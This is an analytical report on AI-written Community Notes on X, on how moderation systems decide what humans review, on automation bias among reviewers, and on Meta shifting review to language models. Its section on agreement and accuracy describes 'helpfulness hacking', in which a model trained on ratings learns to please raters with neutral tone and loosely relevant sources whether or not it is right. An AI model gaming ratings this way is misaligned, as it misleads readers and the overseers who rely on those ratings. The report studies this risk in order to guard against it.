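The human success rate of 9.0% is half of what Li and Bakker found, but the two figures describe different sets of notes:

| | AI notes that became helpful | Human notes that became helpful | Human notes counted |
|---|---|---|---|
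| R Street Institute, September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% | All on X |
| Li and Bakker, November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.07% | 18.02% | Only those on posts where their AI writer also published a note |
| De and colleagues, from the start of Collaborative Notes to May 2026 | 14.1% | 9.0% | All ordinary ones on X |

The human-written notes that Li and Bakker studied were all on posts that several users had doubted and an AI system had flagged as worth correcting. Such posts get attention, so the notes on them get ratings. Across the whole platform, people also write notes on posts that hardly anyone sees or that don't need one. The human average is therefore lower because of which posts people choose as well as how well they write, so the gap between 14.1% and 9.0% doesn't prove that AI systems write better notes.

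### Are people still in charge?

When X announced AI writers in July 2025, it promised "Humans still in charge", which Indicator called "a classic case of protesting too much". Li and colleagues defend the arrangement, arguing that trust in Community Notes comes from who evaluates the notes rather than who drafts them. If raters with opposing views must approve every note, it shouldn't matter much whether a person or a language model wrote it.

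In the last step, human raters must approve each AI-written note before ordinary users see it, and they turn down most of them. But raters can only approve notes they are shown, and models now decide much of what they are shown.

The selection model learns from posts that received helpful notes in the past. If the left and right have never agreed on notes about some subject, the model will learn to skip posts about it, and raters will get fewer chances to agree. Before selection, the largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which people wrote a helpful note, and after selection it contained 55.8%. The model would therefore have skipped nearly a quarter of the posts in the feed on which people wrote helpful notes.

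Deletion reduces the raters' role more, because it replaces their verdict with a forecast. If 60% of raters would call a note helpful and the rest would reject it, there is a 6% chance that three raters chosen at random would all reject it. Early raters may not be random either. CJR describes a note refuting a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy that became helpful within about three hours. The person who had posted the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and it lost its status about a day after its approval. Organising three hostile ratings would be much easier than organising a campaign like that. The deletion model has some protection against this, since it receives data on how ratings divide by viewpoint and could learn to discount rejection from one side. The Community Writer may also try again with a revised note.

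SpaceXAI's best reply is that contributors can add notes to any important post they think the models have skipped, without using the feeds. Many seem to do so, since 30% of noted posts have only human notes. The feeds themselves also start with users' doubts about posts. Some automatic sorting seems unavoidable, because if every draft went to a vote, raters would spend much of their time on notes about jokes. But the reply depends on having enough human writers, and they may lose interest if an AI writer usually submits a note before they do.

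A separate concern is that by June 2026 the platform's owner ran both the AI writer behind most of the visible notes and the system that scored them. SpaceXAI has partly addressed this by publishing the writer's code and a list of its accounts, and anyone can download the ratings and recompute the scores. In *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, Mantzarlis (2025) described an AI writer, Zesty Walnut Grackle, that had published 1,143 notes in eleven weeks, more than any other contributor. Keith Coleman, who runs the product at X, told Indicator that the growing number of AI notes shows that people value them. However, any blind spot in the Community Writer will affect a large share of the notes on X.

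### Agreement and accuracy

Helpful status shows that people with different politics approved of a note. Such notes are often accurate, because it is hard to get both sides to approve a false statement that either could easily check. But both sides can believe the same mistake, and a correct note can fail because one side dislikes it. According to ISD, displaying more notes on controversial posts could also be a problem, because X might lose the trust it gets from displaying only notes with broad support.

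AI writers may ease this a little. In R Street Institute's data, 15.8% of AI notes on politics were rated helpful, against 5.7% of human ones. Neutral wording and good sources probably help, though here too the AI writers chose which posts to write notes on.

Training on ratings creates a further risk, which Li and colleagues call "helpfulness hacking". A model rewarded for high ratings may become good at sounding neutral and well sourced whether or not it is right. The Community Writer uses past ratings to select posts, train one of its drafting models, filter drafts and delete notes, so a habit that pleases raters could pass every stage. If links to Reuters impress raters, for example, the writer could learn to include one that only loosely supports its point.

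The screenshot filter is one safeguard, because it compares pictures with their sources regardless of what raters would like. Pleasing two opposed groups is also harder than flattering one. Li and colleagues suggest having one AI system attack a note and another defend it, so that raters can see the weak points before they vote. That could help, but it would give scarce volunteers more to read.

There is little direct evidence on how accurate the notes are. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Allen and others in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but that study covers one subject and predates X's AI writers. Li and Bakker found that AI notes cited more credible sources on average than human notes did. They also found that critical raters tagged similar shares as incorrect, 24.0% of AI notes and 22.6% of human notes, though these tags are the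 raters' opinions.

The known mistakes suggest that human raters catch some serious errors. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that one AI writer dated an incident to September 2025, "after Trump's presidency ended", although he was president again by then. Raters kept that note off the platform.

Raters also never approved a note by the AI writer Zesty Walnut Grackle claiming that footage of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston came from 2017. NewsGuard and the BBC confirmed that the footage was new. But contributors can see proposed notes, and somebody took a screenshot, which spread. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it and later deleted the post. The AI writer eventually corrected itself. The rating system worked as designed, but the false note still reached the public because it looked like a fact-check even without approval.

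A better test would have professional fact-checkers examine a random sample of AI notes without knowing how raters had judged them. The sample should include deleted notes and drafts that never reached a vote, since raters can't correct the decisions to drop them.

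## Deciding which items a person reviews, including edge cases

People vote on every AI-written Community Note before ordinary users see it. Elsewhere on large platforms, software usually decides first and people review only the items it passes to them. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) described this arrangement, in which automated classifiers decided what to leave up, take down or send for human review. Passing an item to a person is called deferral. Choosing which items to defer largely means comparing the drawbacks of human review with those of letting the software decide.

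### Comparing three costs

Suppose a classifier gives a post a probability *p* of breaking a rule. Let *F* be the cost of a false positive, *M* the cost of missing a bad post, and *R* the cost of a reviewer's time. The platform has three options:

- **Remove the post.** It is sound with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*.
- **Leave it up.** It is bad with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *p* × *M*.
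- **Send it to a person.** This costs *R* plus the expected cost of the reviewer's own mistakes.

The system leaves a post up, removes it or sends it to a reviewer, depending on which option has the lowest expected loss. Suppose the loss is *F* = 10 for wrongly removing a post, *M* = 5 for wrongly leaving one up and *R* = 1 for a review, and the reviewer never makes mistakes. If *p* is the probability that a post should be removed, review has a lower expected loss than leaving the post up when 5*p* > 1, or *p* > 0.2. It has a lower expected loss than removal when 10(1 − *p*) > 1, or *p* < 0.9. People therefore review posts with *p* between 0.2 and 0.9, and software handles the rest.

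| *p* | Cost of leaving up | Cost of removing | Cheapest if review costs 1 | Cheapest if review costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 9.5 | Leave up | Leave up |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 7.0 | Review | Leave up |
| 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.0 | Review | Review |
| 0.85 | 4.25 | 1.5 | Review | Remove |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 0.5 | Remove | Remove |

The last column shows what happens when reviewers are scarce. If the queue is full, reviewing one post makes another wait, and the harm the waiting post does adds to the effective cost of review. If that raises the cost from 1 to 2, the band shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.8. At a cost of about 3.3, the band disappears, and the platform removes everything above two-thirds and leaves up everything below.

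*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) criticises platforms' usual practice of fixed thresholds, partly because the number of posts and the number of free reviewers both change over time. If reviewer capacity determined the range of scores sent for human review, that range would narrow on the night of a flood, just as the posts became harder to judge.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly remove 5% of sound posts and miss 10% of bad ones, their errors add 0.5 to the cost of each review in this example, and the band becomes 0.3 to 0.85.

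Someone has to choose these costs, because engineering can't show which ones are right. The ones above treat removing an acceptable post as twice as bad as missing a harmful one. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026), a study by a Google researcher, makes a miss five times as costly as a wrongful removal, and a review half as costly as a wrongful removal. Under those costs, reviewers would see posts with a 10% to 50% chance of breaking the rule, and the platform would remove a post with a 51% chance without human review.

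### Chow's reject option and learning to defer

C. K. Chow, an American engineer, worked out the simplest version of this rule in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. If the penalty is fixed at 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for declining to answer, the machine should decline whenever its most likely answer has a probability below 0.9. *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that later researchers restated this as a trade-off between coverage, the share of items a system decides itself, and the error rate on those items.

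A fixed price makes sense only if whoever takes over does equally well on every item. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes Chow's option as the special case in which the next decision maker's expected loss is constant. Learning to defer drops that assumption. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the quantity to minimise:

total loss = machine's loss on the items it keeps + person's loss on the items it passes on

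Suppose two posts both have *p* = 0.5. One is a joke about the mayor in the reviewer's own language, and she misjudges such posts 5% of the time. The other is in a dialect she barely reads, and she misjudges those 40% of the time. With the costs above, having her review the joke costs about 1.4 and having her review the dialect post costs 4, while leaving either post up costs 2.5. The joke should go to her. The dialect post should go to somebody who knows the dialect or, if there is nobody, stay up, even though Chow's rule would treat the two posts identically.

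Developers can train the classifier first and the deferral rule afterwards, or train both together. Training them together lets the classifier specialize in the posts that people judge no better than it does. *AI, Meet Human* predicts that people will outperform machines on toxic and satirical text because they are better at using context and inferring unstated meaning. The data is hard to get because it must show how well particular reviewers judge particular kinds of post, and reviewers change jobs.

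Moderators can also decide for themselves when to trust the model, an arrangement that *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) tested. A moderator might let the model delete scam links but leave arguments about an election to human reviewers. Such a rule is cruder than a learned one, but the people accountable for the decisions can read and change it.

### Scores that are too high, or too high in Tamil

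All of this assumes that *p* is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of all posts scored 0.8 really do break the rule, but often it isn't. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 comments that human raters had already judged. On ordinary traffic, when the model gave a 0.97 probability that a comment was toxic, an average of only 49% of the raters had called it toxic. Under the example costs above, the model's score would have such a comment removed automatically, but if the raters' share is the right value of *p*, the comment should go to a reviewer.

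This kind of overconfidence is fairly easy to reduce. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks and found all six overconfident. He corrected their scores with temperature scaling, which converts a probability to log-odds and divides by a number fitted on labelled examples. The best divisor ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A score of 0.98 becomes 0.81 with the smallest divisor and 0.61 with the largest, so under the example costs the post moves from automatic removal to human review. The correction cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

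Hu's models were small and fairly old, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and half his items were harmful. A platform would have to refit the divisor on its own feed, where harmful posts are much rarer. Larger recent models seem better calibrated, though the evidence is thin. Yadav asked 14 of them for probabilities on the same 56 comments, and the average gap between probability and outcome ranged from 5 percentage points for GPT-5.6-sol to 19 for Claude Haiku 4.5. With so few comments, the order of the models could easily change in a different sample.

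A correction made in one language may also fail in another. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, tested 25 models that return a probability for each possible answer. They set each model's threshold so that the answers it accepted in English were 95% accurate, then used the same threshold on the same questions in 13 other languages. The accuracy of accepted answers fell to 90.6% in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil, so the error rate among answers that nobody would check roughly doubled. The models were less accurate in these languages, but their confidence fell only about half as much as their accuracy.

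Setting a separate threshold for each language works, and 200 labelled examples per language were nearly enough, but it requires more human work. To get back to 95% accuracy, the models could handle 85% of the English questions without a person, but only 60% of the Tamil ones. A platform that wanted equal accuracy would have to send people 40% of its Tamil items and 15% of its English ones, and it probably employs far fewer people who read Tamil.

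Recalibration doesn't help when a model can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. If 30% of claims are true, a model that gives every claim a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a reviewer tell which claims are true. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in lower-resource languages, where every method they tried was weak at separating true statements from false ones.

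A model's stated confidence can also be a poor guide to its errors on unfamiliar subjects. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) asked five large models to state their confidence on medical questions, using 200 questions from each test. On a specialist-level test, the models got between 31% and 58% right. The chance that a right answer had received higher confidence than a wrong one ranged from 41% to 61%, where guessing would give 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was slightly more confident when it was wrong, so no confidence threshold could pick out its mistakes for a doctor to check.

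### What deferral gains in tests

Hu measured the benefit of review by assuming that people take the half of the items on which a model is least confident. Leaving the model only the other half cut its error rate from 17% to 8% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo-2-7B. The same amount of human review helped much less with OLMo because its confidence was a poorer guide to its errors. Yet OLMo had the second-lowest calibration error of the six models, after Qwen2.5-32B, so calibration error is a poor predictor of whether deferral will work.

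In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a second program to predict when a moderation model is wrong. The program uses the model's token probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it called a case inconclusive. Most of the researchers work for Zefr, a company that sells moderation services. For GPT-4o mini on a set of English texts, they report an expected cost of $38 with their program, compared with $132 with a simple confidence threshold.

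The improvement is real but much smaller than it looks. About 900 decisions were in the test, and GPT-4o mini got 150 of them wrong. The published scores imply these results:

| | Decisions sent to people | Of those, model was wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple confidence threshold | 331 | about 117 | 35% |
| Trained program | 148 | about 105 | 71% |

Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at 64% of the cost of a mistake. Review therefore lowers the total cost only if the model was wrong on more than 64% of the items that people see. The trained program slightly exceeds that rate, and the combined cost of its reviews and missed errors is about 7% lower than the cost of using no reviewers. The simple threshold costs more than using no reviewers. The published figures look better because the formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, once by leaving the error out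 of the total and again by subtracting its cost.

The cost assigned to a mistake is also based on estimates of how many customers a business would lose. It leaves out the harm to people whose posts are wrongly removed or who believe false ones. If a mistake cost ten times as much as a review, even the simple threshold would be well worth using.

Fact-checking systems can abstain too. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) let a GPT-5.4 agent answer "uncertain" when the evidence was weak. It did so on six of 95 claims and got two of the other 89 wrong. A simpler system, which used the same model with web search, had to answer all 95 and also got two wrong. On this test, sending the six uncertain claims to people would have added work without reducing the number of errors compared with the simpler system. But the claims were easy enough that the model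 got 97% right without search, and a harder set might give a different result.

In fact-checking, a model's stated confidence has generally been a poor basis for deciding which claims to pass to a person. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) found that a measure combining a model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning was better calibrated. In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) measured how often models gave a definite verdict. They tested nine models, none newer than OpenAI's o1-preview, on 5,000 claims that fact-checkers had rated true or false. Llama-2 7B gave a definite verdict on as many as 88% of the claims and was right about 60% of the time. GPT-4o was right on up to 89% of the claims it gave a verdict on, but with some prompts it gave one on fewer than 40%. Small organisations are the most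 likely to use small models and have the fewest people to catch a confident mistake.

Current models are far more accurate, but they still report high confidence in most of their answers. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by Lenz Research, part of a company that runs a fact-checking platform, tested five leading models with web search, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, on 1,000 claims from the platform's users. The models rated their confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 on 76% of answers, yet all five chose the same verdict on only 37% of claims. Many of the differences were small, such as True against Mostly True, but on 23% of claims two models were at least two steps apart on a five-step scale. Disagreement between models may therefore be a better reason to send a claim to a person than any one model's confidence, although all five models can make the same mistake.

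### Costs that vary from post to post

The worked example set the harm from every missed post at 5, but some misses do far more harm than others. If the post about the bridge is likely to reach thousands of people tonight, 50 might be more realistic. A person should then look at it even if the chance that it is false is only 2%. The platform therefore has to estimate a post's reach early.

The harm from wrongful removals varies just as much. Losing a holiday joke is a nuisance, but removing the only footage of a police shooting may destroy evidence and mislead everyone who would have seen it.

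It also matters whose posts are wrongly flagged. In Hu's test, two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, flagged as unsafe a sentence in which someone described coming out to their parents as hard but freeing. If a classifier regularly makes this kind of mistake, the same people will repeatedly lose harmless posts, even while the average false-positive rate stays acceptable. A platform could give more weight to false positives on posts like these, but it would first have to measure errors separately for different groups. It would then need to decide how much worse it is to wrongly remove ten posts by one person than one post by each of ten people.

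### Checking a random sample of automated decisions

Under the example rule, nobody looks at a post that scores below 0.2 or above 0.9. A bad post that scores 0.05 stays up, and the platform counts that decision as a success. It also counts the removal of a sound post that scores 0.97 as a success, unless the post's author appeals. The platform could therefore have excellent figures for the posts its reviewers see without knowing whether most of its decisions are right.

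The gap also damages later versions of the classifier. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* points out that people review only the posts the system sends them, and their decisions become training data. A classifier that wrongly gives low scores to a new kind of scam therefore gets no examples of it to learn from.

Checking only posts inside the review band can't reveal whether scores outside it are accurate, so people also need to review a random sample of automated decisions, whatever their scores. Suppose software leaves up a million posts a day with an average score of 0.002, which implies about 2,000 bad ones. Reviewers check 1,000 of these posts at random and find ten that break the rules. The best estimate is then 10,000 bad posts a day, with a probable range of 5,000 to 18,000, so the scores are clearly too low.

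These reviews test whether the scores can be trusted, which affects all one million posts. They look wasteful only under the cost rule, because 990 of the 1,000 posts were fine.

A purely random sample would contain few posts in smaller languages, so a platform should sample each language separately and then weight the results. It should sample both removed posts and posts left up. The reviewers should not see the software's decision, because they might simply agree with it. Outsiders can't do this checking without data. Mor notes in *Meta’s Oversight Board’s Report on AI* that the Board's 2024 paper recommended giving researchers access to data on how AI affects moderation.

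### What is missing in an edge case

An edge case is an item for which the rule, the evidence or the model's training gives no clear answer. Low model confidence often fails to identify these items. In Yadav's test, the cheap model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying the comments on which human raters disagreed most. It worked much better to ask the model narrower questions, such as whether a comment was a threat or an insult, and count how many answers were borderline. This advantage disappeared when Yadav repeated the test on hate speech from another platform.

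Sending disputed comments to people didn't reduce the expected cost either. If half of all raters call a comment toxic, half will disagree with either decision, even if a person makes it. A platform would need another reason to have people review such posts, such as giving the author a decision from someone who can explain it.

How a person can help with a case depends on why it is unresolved. Bachar and colleagues let their models answer "inconclusive" when the evidence is insufficient or the policy doesn't cover the case. They send the first kind to senior reviewers and use the second to revise the guidelines. In other cases, people have the facts and understand the rule but still disagree about what matters more. These need a value judgement from someone with the authority to make it.

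Reviewing **satire** mostly requires knowing what the joke is mocking. In a 2021 case known as the "two buttons" meme, a Facebook user posted a cartoon of a sweating figure with the Turkish flag for a face, choosing between two buttons. One denied the Armenian genocide and the other said that the victims deserved it. Read literally, both statements are hateful, but the joke is that the same people make both even though they contradict each other. One moderator thought the cartoon broke the rule on hate speech, and another thought it broke a rule on cruel and insensitive content. The Oversight Board overturned the removal. A reviewer who knew the meme and the history could have reached that decision sooner, and it would have helped if Meta's published rules had included its exception for satire.

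**Posts that quote or condemn harmful language** often need a clearer rule. In 2024 a Pakistani news outlet posted a video of a speech in parliament in which a politician talked of hanging public officials. Meta's automated systems flagged it 45 times as possible incitement. Two human reviewers then applied the same rule to the video and reached opposite conclusions. Specialists decided that it broke no rule, and the Oversight Board agreed. Another reviewer would only have broken the tie, while telling all reviewers how to treat news reports of violent language would also settle the next such case. Researchers have long considered such posts hard for machines to judge. *GPT4 v the Oversight Board* tested GPT-4 on the Board's hate-speech decisions because existing tools struggled with posts that repeat hateful language to oppose it.

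**Reclaimed slurs** require reviewers to know something about the speaker. In the Board's 2022 decision *Reclaiming Arabic Words*, an Instagram account devoted to queer Arab culture had posted pictures of insults used against effeminate men, with a caption explaining that the aim was to take away the words' power. Meta's rules allowed this, but its moderators removed the post, restored it on appeal and removed it again after another report. The evidence was in the caption and on the account's profile, so reviewers are more likely to make this mistake if a system shows them only the picture and the offending word. If the speaker's identity is unclear, or the speaker belongs to a different group, reviewers have to make a value judgement about who may use the word.

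Judging content in **dialects and languages with little training data** also requires information about how people use the words. Du and colleagues found that models were 37 percentage points less accurate at judging toxicity in Swahili than on the same items in English. The rule itself may be clear to anyone who speaks the language. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, relay Meta's claim that its newer models can work in 98% of the languages people speak online. That figure doesn't show how well the models work in each language, and a company could overestimate their accuracy by testing on machine translations. On one reading test, models' shortfall in Tamil was 15 points when a person had translated the questions but only 6 when a language model had.

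**Breaking events** are hard to check because the necessary information may not exist yet. Stanford's Cyber Policy Center warns that AI fact-checking could do worse on breaking news for this reason. A platform may also change its thresholds in a hurry. After the Hamas attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, Meta lowered the confidence its classifiers needed before removing violent material. Under the cost rule, this meant treating misses as more harmful than before. Its systems then removed an Instagram video of the aftermath of a strike at or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, and the software rejected the user's appeal without human review. Meta later restored the video behind a warning screen. In such cases, a temporary measure like the warning screen is often better than a final decision, provided that someone returns to the post when more is known.

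**Newsworthy violations** need a value judgement. After Sudan's military coup in 2021, a Facebook user posted a video of a civilian with a severe head wound. Nobody disputed what it showed, and Meta's rule on graphic violence prohibited it. Meta removed the video, then restored it with a warning screen nearly five weeks later because of its public interest. The Oversight Board upheld the decision to restore it in 2022. A better classifier would have been more certain that the video broke the rule and so less likely to send it to a person. The platform therefore needs another way to find these posts, such as sending reviewers graphic footage from places with an uprising or a war, regardless of its classifier score.

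**True statements that mislead** may contain no error that looking up the facts would reveal. In early 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* published an article about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline, that health officials were investigating, was accurate. By Facebook's count, the article was the most viewed link on its platform in the United States that quarter. Many readers presumably concluded that the vaccine had killed him, which the investigation never established. A rule can help by defining which omissions count, as Meta's Missing context rating does, but someone still has to judge what readers will infer and how much explanation a true statement needs.

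Tests give little idea of how well AI systems would judge claims that are neither clearly true nor clearly false. Qazi and colleagues left out every claim that fact-checkers had rated misleading or lacking context, because those labels vary so much between organisations. In Lenz Research's study, all five models agreed 54% of the time when most of them chose True, but only 5% of the time when most chose Mostly True.

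## Reviewers who work with AI systems, and reviewers replaced by them

Reviewers who receive a doubtful post often also see the software's assessment of it, which may be a score, a suggested verdict or a written explanation. This saves time, but it also encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept machine output that one should reject. The number of mistakes therefore doesn't necessarily fall when a reviewer is added or rise when one is removed. In 2026 Meta began removing reviewers on a very large scale.

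### When a reviewer makes good software worse

Suppose software gives each claim a verdict of true or false and is right with probability *a*. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of its mistakes, but also wrongly overturns a share *w* of its correct verdicts. Their accuracy together is:

*a* × (1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

The reviewer helps only if the mistakes corrected, (1 − *a*) × *c*, outnumber the correct verdicts spoiled, *a* × *w*. Here is an invented reviewer who corrects half of the software's mistakes and overturns 5% of its correct verdicts:

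| Software alone | Software and reviewer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81.5% | +11.5 points |
| 90% | 90.5% | +0.5 points |
| 98% | 94.1% | −3.9 points |

The reviewer is equally careful in every row, but better software leaves fewer mistakes to catch and more correct verdicts that the reviewer could wrongly overturn. To improve on software that is right 98% of the time, this reviewer would have to overturn no more than about 1% of its correct verdicts.

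*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI systems working together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Together they tended to do better than either alone when the people outperformed the AI system, and worse than the AI system alone when it outperformed the people. In one experiment, software correctly sorted 73% of hotel reviews into genuine and fake, people sorted 55% correctly, and people with the software's help sorted 69% correctly. In another, people correctly identified 81% of bird pictures and software 73%, but together they identified 90%.

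Beating the better of the two is a demanding test. The combinations did clearly better than people working alone, so a fact-checker with no other help may still gain from a fallible assistant. The combinations fell short of the better of the two on decisions, such as choosing a verdict, and did better when creating things, such as text. The AI systems in these experiments are now old, so the averages are a poor guide to current ones.

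### What people do with a wrong verdict

The best-known experiments on fact-checking are also several model generations old. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers judge claims that can be checked on Wikipedia. Some saw only the claim, some also saw passages from a search system, and some saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation. People who read the explanations worked faster than those who read the passages and were about as accurate. When ChatGPT was wrong, however, they judged only 35% of the claims correctly and accepted its verdict on the rest.

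DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed people political headlines with fact-checks from an early version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its checks did not make participants better overall at telling true headlines from false ones. Participants believed true headlines less when ChatGPT had labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when its check was inconclusive.

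Newer models give people fewer wrong verdicts to follow, and the AI fact-checks that Renault and his co-authors tested improved people's beliefs on average. But someone who has seen a model get 50 verdicts right in a row has less reason to check the next one, and may well be more likely to miss an error.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied people checking facts in AI-written text. An AI rater decided the items on which it was confident and people decided the rest, which worked better than relying on either alone. Giving those people an AI assistant raised their accuracy further. They relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it displayed only search results and evidence.

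Explanations are therefore a weak safeguard, at least in the usual form of a paragraph defending the verdict, which can be fluent even when the verdict is wrong. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Lim and Perrault in which only one of five kinds of explanation improved people's performance, and that one only slightly.

Nguyen-Truong and colleagues also watched 22 lay readers check statistical claims in an article. A browser extension gave them an automatic checker, a chatbot, a table of the underlying data and a tool for drawing charts. Some readers started with the AI tools and confirmed the answers by hand, some did the reverse, and some used both side by side. The readers mainly used charts to check the AI's conclusions. Their trust grew when several tools agreed and fell when the AI's answers were inconsistent.

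As with manipulation detectors, agreement between tools is weak evidence if they share a mistake, but a chart the reader builds from the data might expose that mistake. The study was exploratory and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the extension made anyone more accurate.

### Keeping the reviewer's judgement independent

One way to limit automation bias is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this along with two other ways of making people think first, including a delay before the machine's answer appeared. With these designs, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than when they were simply shown a suggestion and an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. The study is old, and its 199 participants were choosing healthier ingredients for meals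 rather than verifying content.

In fact-checking, a reviewer could record a verdict on a photograph of a flood before seeing the software's, and pass the case to a colleague if the two differ. Because the reviewer has to do the whole job each time, this makes more sense for a sample of cases, or for those where a mistake would do serious damage, than for the whole queue.

Si and colleagues tested another design, in which ChatGPT argued both for and against each claim and readers decided whether it was true. When the usual one-sided explanation was wrong, seeing both sides raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56%. When the one-sided explanation was right, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%, because readers also saw a plausible argument for the wrong answer. Overall, two-sided explanations were not significantly better than plain search results. They seem most useful where the software is often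 wrong, but showing only the sources might be simpler there.

### Correcting the model's reasoning

A reviewer who spots a mistake also needs a way to fix it. Telling a chatbot that it has relied on a hoax website often produces an apology and a new answer that still leans on the hoax. Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *CO-FACTCHECKER*, let the expert change the model's written reasoning instead:

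1. A retrieval program searches for evidence about the claim.
2. A reasoning model writes out its steps, then gives a verdict and a short explanation.
3. The expert reads the steps and comments in ordinary language, for example that one source is a hoax site or that a ban on some guns is not a ban on all guns.
4. A smaller model turns the comments into edits. It deletes a step, rewrites a step or adds guidance about where the reasoning should go next.
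5. The reasoning model continues from the edited steps and reaches a new verdict. The expert can then repeat the process.

Sahnan and colleagues support the idea with a proof. In a conversation, the faulty step stays in the text the model reads, however many corrections follow. They assume the step keeps some influence as long as it is there. Under this assumption, the expected error in a conversation is at least *L*\* + β, where *L*\* is the lowest expected error the model could achieve without the step and β is greater than zero. Editing can delete the step and so avoid this added error.

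The proof depends mostly on its assumption, since there would be no penalty to avoid if a retracted step had no effect on the model. The proof also concerns the best possible edit, which the small editing model may not find.

The automatic tests used 987 claims from four fact-checking sites and 172 claims from Snopes that were neither wholly true nor wholly false. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1:

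| | Four sites | Snopes |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Model corrected in conversation | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Co-FactChecker | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Feedback clearly helped the model, but the lead over conversation is uncertain. The 95% intervals for that lead include zero on both sets, running from −0.04 to 0.12 on the first and from −0.001 to 0.14 on the second. On the Snopes claims, the lead also shrank from 8 points with a small model to 2 points with two larger ones, including GLM 5.2.

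The "expert" in these tests was another language model, GPT-4o mini, which could read the published fact-check, while a real expert would not have one to consult. Even with this help, the scores stayed low, partly because the system had to choose between similar labels such as "mostly false" and "mixture".

Sahnan and colleagues then asked two professional fact-checkers and three researchers to try both methods on a pool of 14 claims. Overall, they preferred editing and found it took less effort, although one person needed a couple of rounds to realise that the reasoning was changing in place. They rated how useful this kind of collaboration would be for professional work at 3.3 out of 5. The model often treated thin evidence as sufficient and speculated about the rest. It also confused what people had said with a journalist's paraphrase, which a professional would notice at once. In one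 case the editing model misunderstood a comment, and the reasoning went so wrong that it was hard to fix.

Nobody in the Co-FactChecker trial checked the claims without AI, so the trial can't show whether the method beats a fact-checker working alone. The expert also reads the model's verdict before giving an opinion. Co-FactChecker makes it easier to act on a disagreement, but the expert still has to notice that something is wrong.

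### Meta hands reviews to language models

In 2025 Meta claimed that large language models outperformed people in "select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. On March 19, 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced systems "over the next few years", once they consistently did better than its existing methods, and would rely less on outside vendors. These vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* notes that Meta employed thousands of contractors and didn't disclose how many it would cut.

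Under the announced plan, AI would handle repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing their methods. People would design, train and evaluate the systems and make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* similarly reserves the "most nuanced, complex, and high-stakes decisions" for people.

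The change came faster than "the next few years" suggests. On June 25, the Financial Times' *Meta looks to AI to review harmful content in cost-cutting drive* (2026) first reported that Meta was accelerating its plans. Four people familiar with the matter said language models had replaced about 50% of human review requests, according to ifeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). For some kinds of content, the reduction could exceed 90% by the end of the year.

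Accounts of the report disagree about when the models took over the first half of these requests. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says 2025. ifeng and Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* say "this year", meaning 2026. The later date is more likely, because two separate accounts agree on it and Meta was still describing its results as early tests in March. If so, half of these requests moved to the models in six months at most.

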